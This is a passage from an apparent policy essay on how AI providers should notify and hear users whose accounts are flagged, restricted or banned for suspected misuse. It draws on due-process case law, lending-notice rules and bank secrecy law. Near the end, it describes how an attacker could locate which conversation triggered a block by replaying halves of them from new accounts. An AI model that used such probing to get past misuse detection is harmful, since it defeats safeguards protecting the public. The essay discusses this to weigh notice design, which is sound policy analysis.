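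The bill as introduced also exempted "opinions, predictions, scores" from the duty to correct errors, and a summary by PolicyRisk lists the same limit in the law. So even a covered customer might get a wrong date or name corrected without any change to her score. Human review would be her better remedy. The bill's definition of it is worth borrowing. The reviewer must have training, consider the primary evidence, be able to overturn the decision and not defer to the system by default. But only the attorney general can enforce the law, and individuals cannot sue, as the privacy group EPIC points out.

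California's regulations on automated decisions have a similar gap. They cover significant decisions about finance, housing, education, work and health care, so an ordinary AI account ban falls outside them even without a security exemption. They also exclude systems whose outputs receive meaningful human review, while Colorado has no such blanket exclusion, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people stronger rights to see and dispute their files, but it mainly covers businesses that supply information about people to others.

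### Whether a legislature could require reasons and appeals

Texas and Florida tried to impose such duties on large social media platforms in 2021. Texas's HB 20 requires a platform that removes a user's post to explain why and allow an appeal. Florida's SB 7072 requires written notice within seven days when a platform removes content or bans a user, with a "thorough rationale" and an explanation of how the platform found the material. Users can claim up to $100,000 in damages for a violation of the Florida law. Both laws also restrict what platforms may remove, and trade associations challenged them under the First Amendment.

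In 2022 the Eleventh Circuit held that Florida's explanation rule was probably unconstitutional because the burden and the penalties could discourage platforms from moderating at all. But the Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas rule, partly because platforms already gave reasons and heard appeals for much of what they removed. Both courts drew on *Zauderer* (1985), in which the Supreme Court allowed governments to require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services if the requirement is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.

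In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both rulings without deciding whether the explanation rules were valid. The trade associations had brought facial challenges, which seek to strike down a law across its applications rather than in one company's case. The Court said the lower courts had not examined enough of those applications, as JURIST's *Supreme Court orders new review of Florida, Texas social media laws* (2024) explains. It did say that platforms make protected expressive choices when they select and arrange posts for a feed, and it told the lower courts to ask whether the explanation rules unduly burden that expression.

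The Florida case returned to the trial court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida. In June 2026, the court's *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026) refused to decide the case for either side without a trial. The judge wrote that provisions the Eleventh Circuit had faulted, including the explanation rule, were unconstitutional in many applications, but he found too many factual disputes to rule on the broad challenge. Atkins (2026) reported in *Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial* that he sent the case to a bench trial in September. NetChoice and CCIA (2026), the associations that sued, argue that the explanation rule fails even the *Zauderer* test.

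The judge also thought Florida's requirement that platforms apply their standards consistently was probably too vague, at least for some platforms, because a jury could severely punish one decision that seemed inconsistent with another. A legislature writing rules for misuse scores would be safer requiring a notice or a deadline, which a court can check, than requiring fairness across millions of cases.

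### Does the free speech argument fit an AI account?

*Moody* protects companies that combine other people's posts into what the Court called a "single speech product". An AI provider that closes an account stops serving a customer, much as an email company might, and does not compile or publish anything. The Florida plaintiffs limited their claim to sites that curate and disseminate third-party speech, and expressly excluded email and messaging.

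Another Florida case suggests that courts may treat rules about accounts more leniently than rules about posts. In October 2026 an appeals court allowed the state to enforce a ban on social media accounts for children under 14. The court said the law implicates the First Amendment but is probably content-neutral (The Free Speech Center, *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law*, 2026). The comparison is imperfect because that law limits who may have an account and does not require companies to explain their decisions.

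Providers have two serious replies. The first is that a model's answers may be the provider's own speech, which would make deciding what the model refuses an expressive choice. This reply is stronger for a stricter refusal boundary than for a ban, because a ban ends the answers instead of changing them. The second is that requiring a company to write an explanation compels it to speak. This reply applies to both restrictions, whether or not the restriction itself was expressive.

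*Zauderer* offers a way to answer the second reply if the duty is modest. A provider can state that it suspended an account on a given date over suspected cyber misuse, and link to an appeals page, without taking a position on anything controversial. A duty like Florida's would be much heavier. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Software could fill in a short notice for each one, but if employees spent ten minutes writing each explanation, the work would have required about 1,800 people working 40 hours a week for those six months. A court would probably see the short notice as a reasonable disclosure and have far more doubt about the long one, especially if each mistake could cost the provider $100,000.

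## Deciding how much procedure each restriction needs

An automated notice costs a provider almost nothing, while an hour of an expert reviewer's time can cost more than a subscriber pays in several months. When a government agency takes something away from someone, American courts usually decide how much procedure the agency must provide by applying a test from a 1976 case about disability benefits. The test does not bind AI companies, but it can help them decide which restrictions need only an automated notice and which need a person to review the account.

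### The three factors in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

George Eldridge received Social Security disability benefits until a state agency concluded that he had recovered. Before the payments stopped, the agency told him its tentative view and let him reply in writing. He could have a full hearing afterwards, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one beforehand. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him after weighing three factors:

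1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, because a family that loses it by mistake may have nothing to live on while it waits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court did not require a hearing before disability benefits ended, partly because those benefits do not depend on poverty and a claimant who won later received the missed payments. The Court acknowledged that this could take more than a year, and it counted the length of a wrongful loss as part of the harm. An AI provider can refund a freelancer's subscription, but it can't give back the clients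 she lost while her account was restricted, so in that respect she has a stronger claim to an early review than Eldridge did.

The Court also expected little benefit from an oral hearing, since disability cases depended mostly on doctors' reports. Welfare cases more often depended on whether officials believed the claimant. Misuse cases are closer to the welfare cases, because the provider has the user's messages but may have no other evidence of the user's purpose.

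The parties' estimates of how often the agency made mistakes ranged from 3.3% overall to 58.6%, the reversal rate for one kind of appeal. Anthropic's appeal statistics have a similar gap. In early 2026, 10.6% of appeals succeeded, but only 0.37% of bans were reversed. The Court called the agency's reversal rates relevant but not controlling, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal. A reversal might therefore reflect better evidence, just as a penetration tester might win her account back by producing a contract that the first reviewer never saw.

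### The parts of a hearing, and when to hold it

A hearing need not resemble a trial. In *Some Kind of Hearing* (1975), the federal appeals judge Henry Friendly listed the separate elements of a hearing, roughly in order of importance. The right-hand column applies them to AI accounts.

| Element | What it could mean for a flagged account |
|---|---|
| An unbiased decision-maker | A reviewer who did not make the first decision |
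| Notice of the proposed action and its grounds | A message naming the restriction and the suspected kind of misuse |
| A chance to argue against it | A reply that the reviewer must read |
| A right to present evidence and witnesses | A testing contract, or a client who confirms it |
| Knowledge of the opposing evidence | A list of the flagged conversations |
| Cross-examination | Questions about how the classifier reached its finding |
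| A decision based only on the evidence presented | No reliance on signals that the user had no chance to answer |
| Representation | A lawyer or employer who can write on the user's behalf |
| A record of the evidence | Saved copies of the messages and flags |
| Written findings and reasons | A short explanation of the result |

The first three are the constitutional minimum, and courts decide case by case whether to add the others. The Supreme Court has never applied the *Mathews* test to the first, an impartial decision-maker, so a provider that borrows the test shouldn't use it to argue that an impartial reviewer costs too much. Cross-examination would add the least, because a misuse case seldom has a witness to question.

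Courts also require some procedures before a loss and allow others to follow it. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a public employee with a right to keep his job must hear the charges and have a chance to answer before dismissal, but that the full hearing could come afterwards. In an emergency, officials may act before any hearing. *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908) allowed a city to seize food it considered rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards.

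A provider can make the same distinction. If an account seems to be preparing an attack on a power grid, the provider should cut off the relevant help at once and hear the user's side afterwards. If borderline requests from a developer's app build up slowly, warning the developer before restricting access has little downside.

### What a user stands to lose

OpenAI's tests of Daybreak Blue, one of its trusted access tiers, give a rough measure of the private interest. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 90% of proof-of-concept exploit tasks with Blue and 5% without it, so a researcher who lost her Blue approval would lose Sol's help with most of these tasks. Astra's rate rose similarly, from 2.4% to 92%, but Sol is the better guide to what a customer can lose today because OpenAI does not yet offer Blue's looser refusals on Astra.

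She could still write the exploits by hand or try a competitor's model, so the percentages don't translate directly into lost income. They also apply only to Blue members, because account holders without Blue have little of this capability to lose.

In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), a user asks for an exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. Without it, the user gets a refusal or a message that the chat "was flagged for possible cybersecurity risk". A researcher whom OpenAI has not yet approved may therefore collect flags for her ordinary work.

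Losing a whole account can do much wider damage. Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* in 2022 that a San Francisco father had photographed his son's swollen groin because a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the photos as child abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. He lost his email, contacts, phone number and years of family photos. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google still rejected his appeal to restore the account. The case involved stored photos rather than a chatbot, but AI accounts can also hold years of work.

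### What the public stands to lose

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* listed the victims as her mother, her half-brother, and five students and an educator at the local secondary school. About 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

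OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. The Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC wrote that automated systems had flagged conversations describing scenarios of gun violence. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said the company then sent the account to human reviewers to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI did not refer the account to the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI found that she had used a second account.

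The shooting shows how much can depend on a provider's judgment, but it is weak evidence against giving users notice and appeals. OpenAI had found and closed the attacker's account months earlier, and nothing in O'Leary's letter suggests that an appeal slowed the ban. The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT, and the decision that mattered most was whether to call the police.

OpenAI had loosened its criteria for that decision before it wrote the letter. A user no longer has to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI can refer the case, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in OpenAI's detection software.

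British Columbia's chief coroner has ordered an inquest into the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting that will examine the role of AI (JURIST, *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). In September the province sued OpenAI in California, arguing that "one telephone call" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police could have prevented the shooting (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). The province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026).

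Such lawsuits give providers a reason to report more people. If few users who write about violence are planning any, looser reporting criteria will mostly add reports about harmless people, for the same reason that most flags are wrong when misuse is rare. O'Leary's letter gives no estimate of how many. According to Seek Your Sounds, OpenAI has said that a police visit can distress an account holder. Someone the police visit by mistake may never learn the reason for the visit.

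A referral to the police needs most of its procedure beforehand, because the provider can't safely warn the user first and an appeal can't undo a police visit. A trained reviewer should read the surrounding conversations as well as the flagged one, and a second reviewer should check the decision if there is time. The provider can notify the user once doing so would no longer endanger anyone or interfere with an investigation.

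### The test as an inequality

*Mathews* tells courts what to weigh but gives no formula. For a provider considering an additional safeguard for one type of restriction, the test can take this form:

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *q*) × *h*

The left side is the average wrongful loss the safeguard avoids per affected account. It multiplies the share of affected accounts that are innocent (*q*), the share of innocent users the safeguard would rescue (*d*), and the loss each rescued user avoids (*L*). The right side adds the safeguard's cost per account (*c*) to the extra harm it allows, where *h* is the average harm per misuser from delaying the restriction, revealing too much about detection, or restoring the account by mistake. The safeguard is worth adding if the left side is larger.

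The dollar amounts in the table are invented. The shares of innocent accounts for extra checks and bans come from the earlier example of a service with 100 million accounts.

| Restriction and safeguard | *q* | *d* | *L* | Loss avoided per account | Review cost per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week of extra checks, with human review first | 96% | 100% | $5 | $4.80 | $10 |
| Loss of cyber capability, with a two-day review first | 50% | 70% | $1,600 | $560 | $100 |
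| Loss of cyber capability, with a review in the first two days | 50% | 70% | $1,440 | $504 | $100 |
| Permanent ban, with a second review during suspension | 32% | 50% | $500 | $80 | $30 |

Reviewing every account before a week of extra checks would cost $10 per account and save each innocent user at most $5, so it wouldn't be worthwhile even if the reviewers never made a mistake. An automatic message would easily be worth its cost, and OpenAI already shows one. But new flags can extend the checks. Three weeks of them cost an innocent user $15, so a review becomes worthwhile if at least two-thirds of the users checked for that long are innocent. The provider could start with a message and send the account to a person if the checks continue into a third week.

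The table's estimate for the cyber restriction is based on a researcher losing an hour of work a day, worth $80, for the 20 working days an ordinary appeal might take. Reviewing the decision before removing the capability would save more than it cost only if the average misuser did less than $920 of harm during the two extra days of access. Someone with a working exploit could do far more, so the provider should usually remove the capability first and review the decision within two days. The researcher would then lose $160 of work instead of $1,600.

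Even this later review can fail the test if the reviewers are careless. If they mistakenly restored 5% of the misusers, the review would do more harm than good if each restored misuser then caused more than about $16,000 of damage. In biology, if one in 100,000 wrongly restored accounts led to a pandemic costing $1 trillion, the average harm would be $10 million per account, and a provider that followed the formula literally would never restore a virologist's access. A better approach is a narrower restriction, in which the provider withholds the most dangerous help, leaves the rest of the account working, and lets the virologist's institution vouch for her before it returns more.

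A second review before a ban becomes permanent is easier to justify. The account is already suspended, so waiting doesn't expose anyone to more misuse, and the user already knows that something is wrong. Even if the second reviewer catches only half of the mistakes, the review is worth its $30 cost when a permanent ban would cost an innocent user more than about $190.

The total cost could still be very high. Reviewing all 11.4 million of Anthropic's bans from the first half of 2026, at half an hour each, would have occupied about 5,500 people full time for those six months, while reviewing only the 398,000 appeals would have taken about 190. A provider could automatically give a second review to established accounts that it bans for suspected serious misuse, where mistakes do the most harm. It could wait for an appeal before reviewing accounts that it closes within minutes of sign-up.

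### When the score itself is wrong

Individual reviews are an expensive way to correct a fault that affects thousands of accounts. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron studied government software that made decisions about welfare and other benefits. Programmers had sometimes changed the rules while translating them into code, so the same error affected everyone with similar circumstances. Citron argued that the *Mathews* test should count the benefit of a correction to everyone affected, not only the person who complained. A $200,000 investigation that corrected a fault affecting 5,000 security researchers would cost $40 per researcher, less than half the cost of an individual review in the table.

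In *The Scored Society* (2014), Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale called for regulators to test private scoring systems and for people to be able to challenge decisions based on them. They also suggested letting consumers see how hypothetical changes would affect their credit scores. This would work badly for misuse scores. Borrowers who learn that paying bills on time raises their scores may become safer borrowers, but showing attackers which wording lowers their scores makes them harder to catch. A provider could instead let independent auditors test how hypothetical changes affect the scores.

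Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz, in *Big Data and Due Process* (2014), proposed that companies disclose what kinds of predictions they make about people and what kinds of data they use. They also wanted a neutral arbiter to hear complaints. For misuse scores, an arbiter would keep the team that built the classifier from judging its own mistakes. The arbiter should also be able to order an investigation of the classifier, because reopening single accounts would not fix a fault in it.

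### Dignity and guesswork

Soon after *Mathews*, the law professor Jerry Mashaw objected that its test weighs accuracy and cost but leaves out dignity. A user may want to know the accusation and answer it even if the answer is unlikely to change the result, but the inequality gives such an answer almost no value.

The Court did not take the test that far. It used the three factors to decide when Eldridge would get a full hearing, and it still described notice of the case and a chance to meet it as the essence of due process. Yeazell (1986), in *Fair Hearing*, found that the same ideal had spread to institutions that the Constitution does not cover, as a "right to know why and to respond". A provider can treat this right as a minimum and use the inequality only to decide whether to add further procedure, such as a second reviewer. Secrecy may justify notifying a user late, but a permanent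 restriction without notice denies the user both parts of the right.

The other objection is that the weights are guesses. Justice William Brennan made it in his dissent in *Mathews*, calling the majority's view that Eldridge faced only a limited loss "speculative". After the benefits stopped, the family lost their home to foreclosure, creditors took their furniture, and Eldridge, his wife and their children slept in one bed.

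A provider can reduce the guesswork by working out what value of a number would change its decision. For example, it doesn't need to know exactly what an innocent user loses from a ban if it can establish that the loss is usually above $190. To find out, it can ask reinstated users how much work they lost. Parkin (2012) observed that the facts behind many procedural safeguards go out of date. These answers will too, so the provider should repeat the exercise when it releases a more capable model or changes its restrictions.

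In Eldridge's case, a court did the balancing, though it gave substantial weight to the officials' judgment. An AI provider would choose the numbers itself, and it has a conflict of interest because it pays for the reviews while its users bear most of the harm from mistakes. Better data won't remove that conflict, but if the provider publishes its assumptions, users and regulators can replace the ones they doubt and redo the calculation.

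## Telling the user: adverse action notices in lending

Lenders also score people, often with secret formulas, and since the 1970s US law has required them to explain a refusal. In lending and credit reporting law, an adverse action is a refusal or a worsening of terms that triggers a duty to notify. These laws don't cover access to an AI model, but they deal with a problem AI providers share, which is how to give reasons for a score without publishing the scoring system.

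### What a lender has to write

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers Regulation B, which implements the act. In 1976, Congress added a requirement that lenders give applicants reasons for adverse actions. This makes it harder for lenders to hide discriminatory reasons and may help applicants spot mistakes.

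Under CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender may close an existing account, or take other adverse action on it, before notifying the customer, but must give notice within 30 days of the action. This second deadline is the closer match for AI providers, which mostly restrict people who are already customers.

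The written notice must describe the action, identify the lender and its regulator, and give the principal reasons in specific terms. Instead of giving the reasons, the lender can tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them, and it must then answer within 30 days of the request. A lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score, since either answer only restates the refusal.

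The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, limits how much the lender must reveal. It says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. But the lender must have scored that factor, and it can't leave out a principal reason even if the applicant would find it puzzling.

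When a lender decides in stages, the notice must give reasons from the stage the applicant failed. If the score was high enough but an employee refused the loan, the notice must give the employee's reasons. If the score fell in a middle range and an employee made the final decision, the notice must give reasons from both the score and the employee's review. OpenAI's process also has stages, from automated checks to occasional manual review. A provider that followed the lending rule would have to record which stage led to the restriction, and couldn't cite flags if the real reason was that a reviewer doubted the user's explanation.

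Regulation B also lets a lender ask for missing information in writing, set a reasonable deadline and warn that it will not consider the application further without a reply. A provider could do the same, asking a penetration tester for her client's written permission before deciding whether to withdraw her access to cyber capabilities.

The duties are lighter for some customers. A business with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks for them, which might suit large API customers with legal staff. Regulation B also doesn't count a lender's response to a default on an account as adverse action. A misuse risk score is partly a guess about what someone intends, whereas a missed payment is a recorded fact that the borrower can check. This difference weakens any argument by a provider that a misuser resembles a borrower who has stopped paying.

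### The score and where it came from

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds duties when a company acts on a report from a consumer reporting agency, a business that collects information on people and supplies it to others for decisions about them. Section 615 (full text on govinfo) covers employers, landlords and insurers as well as lenders. If the company used a credit score, it must disclose the score, its possible range and the key factors that lowered it. It must also identify the agency, explain that the agency did not make the decision, and tell the person how to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it.

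If unpaid debts in a credit report led a lender to refuse a loan, the CFPB's commentary requires the lender to mention the debts. Disclosing only that it consulted a credit report isn't enough. Giving the key factors behind the applicant's credit score doesn't satisfy ECOA either, because the lender may have refused the loan for another reason.

What a borrower can find out depends on where the lender got its information. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a lender that reviews an applicant's rental history. If the history came in a consumer report, the lender must identify the company that supplied it. If it came from another outside source, such as a landlord, section 615 entitles the applicant to learn only the nature of the information, and only by asking in writing.

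The same issue arises with the abuse scores that Microsoft supplies to companies building on Azure. A rule modelled on section 615 would require those companies to tell a restricted user that the score came from Microsoft and how to contact Microsoft about it.

Lenders' duty to disclose the score itself does not suit misuse scores well, because attackers could use the number to test their wording. A tier reveals less because it changes less often. Providers should disclose the account's tier and what it means for the user, and keep the exact score secret.

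### When the duty arises

In *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court decided when an insurer that has checked someone's credit must send a notice. GEICO had checked Ajene Edo's credit score and offered him a standard car policy instead of its cheapest one. It would have made the same offer with a "neutral" score, which didn't consider his credit history. The Court held that GEICO owed him no notice, even though perfect credit might have earned him a better rate, because an action is "based on" a credit report only if the report made a difference.

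The same test works for AI accounts. It compares the service a user gets with the service they would have got if the provider had ignored the account's score. The provider owes the user notice about the score if Astra refuses to write an exploit because the account is under the stricter refusal boundary, but not if Astra would refuse anyone without special access. The provider needs to send the notice only when it applies the stricter setting, not with every refusal.

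The Court worried that if insurers had to notify everyone who missed the best rate, the notices would "go the way of junk mail", a problem it called "hypernotification". It also held that customers don't need another notice at each renewal if the rate stays the same. Likewise, a provider could notify a user when extra checks begin and again only if it extends or tightens them.

Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, objected that companies choose their own neutral score. A company could set it so low that few customers fell below it, and those above it would never learn that an error was costing them money. An AI provider could do something similar by treating every new account as high risk and loosening the restrictions for users it trusts. A mistaken score would then keep a user at the starting level without making anything worse. The baseline should therefore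 be the service that the provider advertises to ordinary customers.

### Turning a score into reasons

Many lenders use a scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up. To find the reasons for a refusal, the lender compares the applicant's points with other people's. In this invented example, an applicant needs 200 points and has 140.

| Factor | Applicant | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall | Average for all applicants | Shortfall |
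|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 65 | 5 | 90 | 30 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 20 | 50 | 30 | 55 | 35 |
| Time at current address | 15 | 35 | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| Recent credit applications | 45 | 52 | 7 | 50 | 5 |
| Total | 140 | 202 | 62 | 225 | 85 |

The CFPB's commentary lets a lender compare the applicant either with people who just passed or with the average for all applicants. A lender that gives two reasons would list credit use and time at address under the first method, and credit use and payment history under the second. Both notices would be lawful, but only the second would prompt the applicant to check her record for a payment wrongly marked as late.

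The calculation is simple because the score is a sum of points. But in many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others. Suppose a provider restricts accounts that score 50 or more, and an ordinary account scores 10. The score rises to 20 if the user only asks for exploits, and to 15 if the user only asks to scan other people's networks. It rises to 80 if the user does both, because together the requests look like preparation for an attack.

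A common way to divide such a score is the Shapley value, which averages a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. Exploit requests add 10 points if counted before the scans and 65 if counted after, so their Shapley value is 37.5. The scans add 5 points if counted first and 60 if counted second, which gives 32.5. The two values add up to the 70-point increase, but a notice that listed them as separate reasons would mislead the user. The accurate reason is the combination, because neither activity alone would have brought the account near the threshold.

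Scores based on conversations are harder to explain, because text doesn't come divided into factors like payment history. A provider could ask the model that flagged a conversation to explain why, but the model may write a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect what produced the flag. A safer design would assign every flag to a fixed category, such as exploit writing or malware, and calculate the score from those categories. The provider could then remove all the flags in one category and recalculate. If the score falls below the threshold, the account would not have reached it without that category, so the notice should name it.

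An accurate reason can still support a wrong decision. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post, reports that three researchers in Germany showed that the most popular explanation methods can't reveal whether a decision was mistaken. For example, a provider might correctly tell an innocent virologist that her questions about viruses raised her score.

### Do the CFPB's 2022 and 2023 circulars still stand?

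In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that lenders must give specific reasons for adverse actions even when they use "black-box" models that they don't fully understand. A 2023 circular, which the CFPB (2024) published in the Federal Register, dealt with lenders that tick the closest reason on a standard form. The bureau wrote that if an algorithm rejected someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

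Another example in the 2023 circular is closer to a misuse score because it involves an existing customer's behaviour. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop, giving "purchasing history" as the reason is probably too vague. The lender would likely need to give details such as the type of shop or the goods bought.

According to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Its Federal Register notice (2025) gave general reasons, mainly that it would issue guidance only where doing so was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. The bureau also argued that much of its past guidance conflicted with the underlying statutes, but it did not cite either circular as an example. It described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

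Lenders must still give specific reasons, because the statute and Regulation B require them. The CFPB amended the regulation in April 2026, but the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination claims, discouraging applicants and special lending programmes. A borrower can still argue that "purchasing history" is too vague, but can't cite the circular as the bureau's current view.

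Enforcement is less certain, because the bureau said in the same withdrawal notice that it was cutting back. Other regulators also enforce the rules, but the advocacy group Better Markets complained that the AI framework of one of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, ignores the risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). By contrast, Crosman (2026) reported in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that the state's new statute on automated decisions will make banks show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan, which is far more than four reasons.

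### Do notices help people?

The justices in *Safeco* also disagreed about this, and neither the majority nor Stevens cited an experiment. The majority expected people to ignore frequent notices, while Stevens deferred to the government's view that consumers benefit from them however common they are.

Later research offers indirect evidence. Tatiana Homonoff, Rourke O'Brien and Abigail Sussman ran a field experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers, some of whom received emails telling them they could view their credit score. Those borrowers were later less likely to fall behind on their payments. However, the experiment tested access to a score rather than reasons for a refusal.

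Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert studied explanations more directly in 2019, using 32 million Reddit posts. Users who received an explanation when moderators removed a post were less likely to have later posts removed. The study was observational, and moderators may have written more explanations in communities whose users were already easier to persuade.

These studies measured whether people changed their behaviour. An innocent user of an AI model may have nothing to change, so it matters more whether a notice helps her get a mistake corrected. A provider could test this by randomly sending some restricted users a detailed notice and others a vague one, then comparing how many in each group win their appeals. Anthropic bans so many accounts that it would have a large enough sample within days.

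### How providers' messages compare

Some OpenAI models and apps still show the message "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk". The user learns that the flags concern cybersecurity, but not what kind of request caused them, when, or what will happen next. This is much like telling a borrower only that her score was too low.

OpenAI's newer wording, "This request requires additional safety checks", is clearer about the effect because it warns of a delay, but it no longer mentions cybersecurity. OpenAI uses the same message for checks on a single request and checks on the whole account, so users can't tell which kind they triggered. OpenAI says developers who lose API access over cyber activity get the error code "cyber_policy".

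Emails can be just as vague. OpenAI tells users to look in their notification for the reason, and its examples of grounds for a warning include "abnormal usage that raises compliance concerns". Anthropic lists "Terms of Service violations" as a ground for a ban. These phrases come from help pages, and the emails may contain more detail. But an email that only cited a breach of internal policy would fail the lending standard, because the user couldn't learn from it which act the company objects to.

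OpenAI does better at telling users what they can do next. A warning can include a deadline for fixing the problem, and a user who receives separate notices about a suspension and another measure gets an appeal link for each.

When a lender worsens one customer's terms and leaves most others alone, it must notify that customer within 30 days. Applying a stricter refusal boundary to an account is a comparable change, so doing it silently would violate the lending rule if it applied to AI providers. OpenAI's system card discloses that the setting exists, but that general disclosure wouldn't be enough, just as a bank couldn't meet its duty by publishing a brochure saying it sometimes cuts credit limits.

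OpenAI explains much more when it suspects the model rather than the user. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, when a task is paused because Astra may have misread the instructions, the user can usually open the findings, read a full explanation and may then be able to let the task continue. Developers can receive an alert with the time, the request number, one of four categories and what OpenAI calls "a customer-safe description". OpenAI could use the same format for misuse notices, with a fixed list of categories and a prepared description of each.

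### Passing the notice through a developer

Under Regulation B, if someone applies to several lenders through a third party and ends up without a loan, every lender that refused must notify them, directly or through the third party. The notice must identify each lender. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender isn't liable for the third party's mistakes if it supplied accurate information on time and kept reasonable procedures to prevent violations.

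An AI provider that can reach end users only through a developer could adopt this rule almost unchanged. In *Safety best practices*, OpenAI promises developers "more actionable feedback" if they send safety identifiers. It could also require them to pass the relevant part of that feedback to the person concerned within a few days and to make clear that OpenAI made the decision. If the developer sends no identifiers and the whole organisation loses access, the developer would have to notify everyone who uses the app.

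In the homework app from the earlier example, a pupil would then learn that OpenAI had blocked him over questions about dangerous chemistry, and his teacher could explain that they were for a school project. The explanation would achieve little, because OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. Passing on the notice is useful only if the company that made the decision can reverse it.

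### Would reasons help attackers?

Providers have a serious argument for vague notices, since detailed ones could show attackers what the system detects. How much a notice helps attackers depends on what they could find out without it.

If one of an attacker's 200 conversations caused an immediate block, he could replay half of them from a new account, see whether the block recurs, and keep halving the group that contains the trigger. He would find the conversation in about eight tests, since 2⁸ is 256, so a notice identifying it would save him about eight accounts. If the provider instead restricts accounts for a pattern across many conversations, or after an unpredictable delay, the search is far harder, and the same notice would tell him much more than he could easily learn himself. Providers should therefore be cautious about identifying individual conversations in an automatic message.

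A notice that names only the category of suspected misuse reveals less than a more detailed one. Someone who asked for ransomware already knows what he asked for, while a researcher may have no idea which part of her work looked suspicious. The main exception is an attacker who disguised his requests as coursework, because he would learn from a notice that mentions malware that the disguise had failed. A provider could measure this risk by giving its own testers notices with different amounts of detail and counting how many attempts they need to get past the safeguards.

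OpenAI already gives some of this help to everyone, including attackers who never receive a notice. Its page about blocked answers advises users to narrow their request, focus on defence and leave out unnecessary exploit details or laboratory procedures. Lending law also shows that a company can give reasons without revealing how its model works, since Regulation B doesn't require lenders to disclose how much each factor counted.

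### When banks must keep quiet, and when they must explain

US banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, usually within 30 days of detecting them. Federal law forbids banks to tell the customer about the report, so that suspects don't move their money or destroy evidence. The ban covers the report and anything that would reveal it, but not the transactions. The bank can still close the account and tell the customer it has done so, although many give no reason for fear of hinting at a report.

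This is a reasonable model for an AI provider's referral to the police, which also has to stay secret while disclosure could harm an investigation. It is a poor model for the restriction itself, because most restrictions involve no investigation and a banned user knows about the ban anyway. The provider should send a referred user the same notice it sends anyone else restricted for the same category of misuse, because sending vague notices only to reported users would reveal the reports.

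The UK takes a middle course on account closures. In 2023 the private bank Coutts closed the accounts of the politician Nigel Farage, and the dispute that followed led the government to tighten the rules. For contracts made since 28 April 2026, banks must usually give customers at least 90 days' notice and an explanation specific enough for them to understand the decision. Exceptions cover suspected serious crime and cases where an explanation would unlawfully tip someone off.

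An AI provider can adopt the duty to explain without the waiting period, since it can't give someone it suspects of building a weapon another 90 days of access. It should be more careful with the crime exception. A misuse risk score is by definition a suspicion of serious harm, so a provider that copied the exception could apply it to almost everyone it restricts. The provider should require a written reason for secrecy in each case, approval by a second person, and a date on which the secrecy ends unless renewed.

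### A vague notice redrafted

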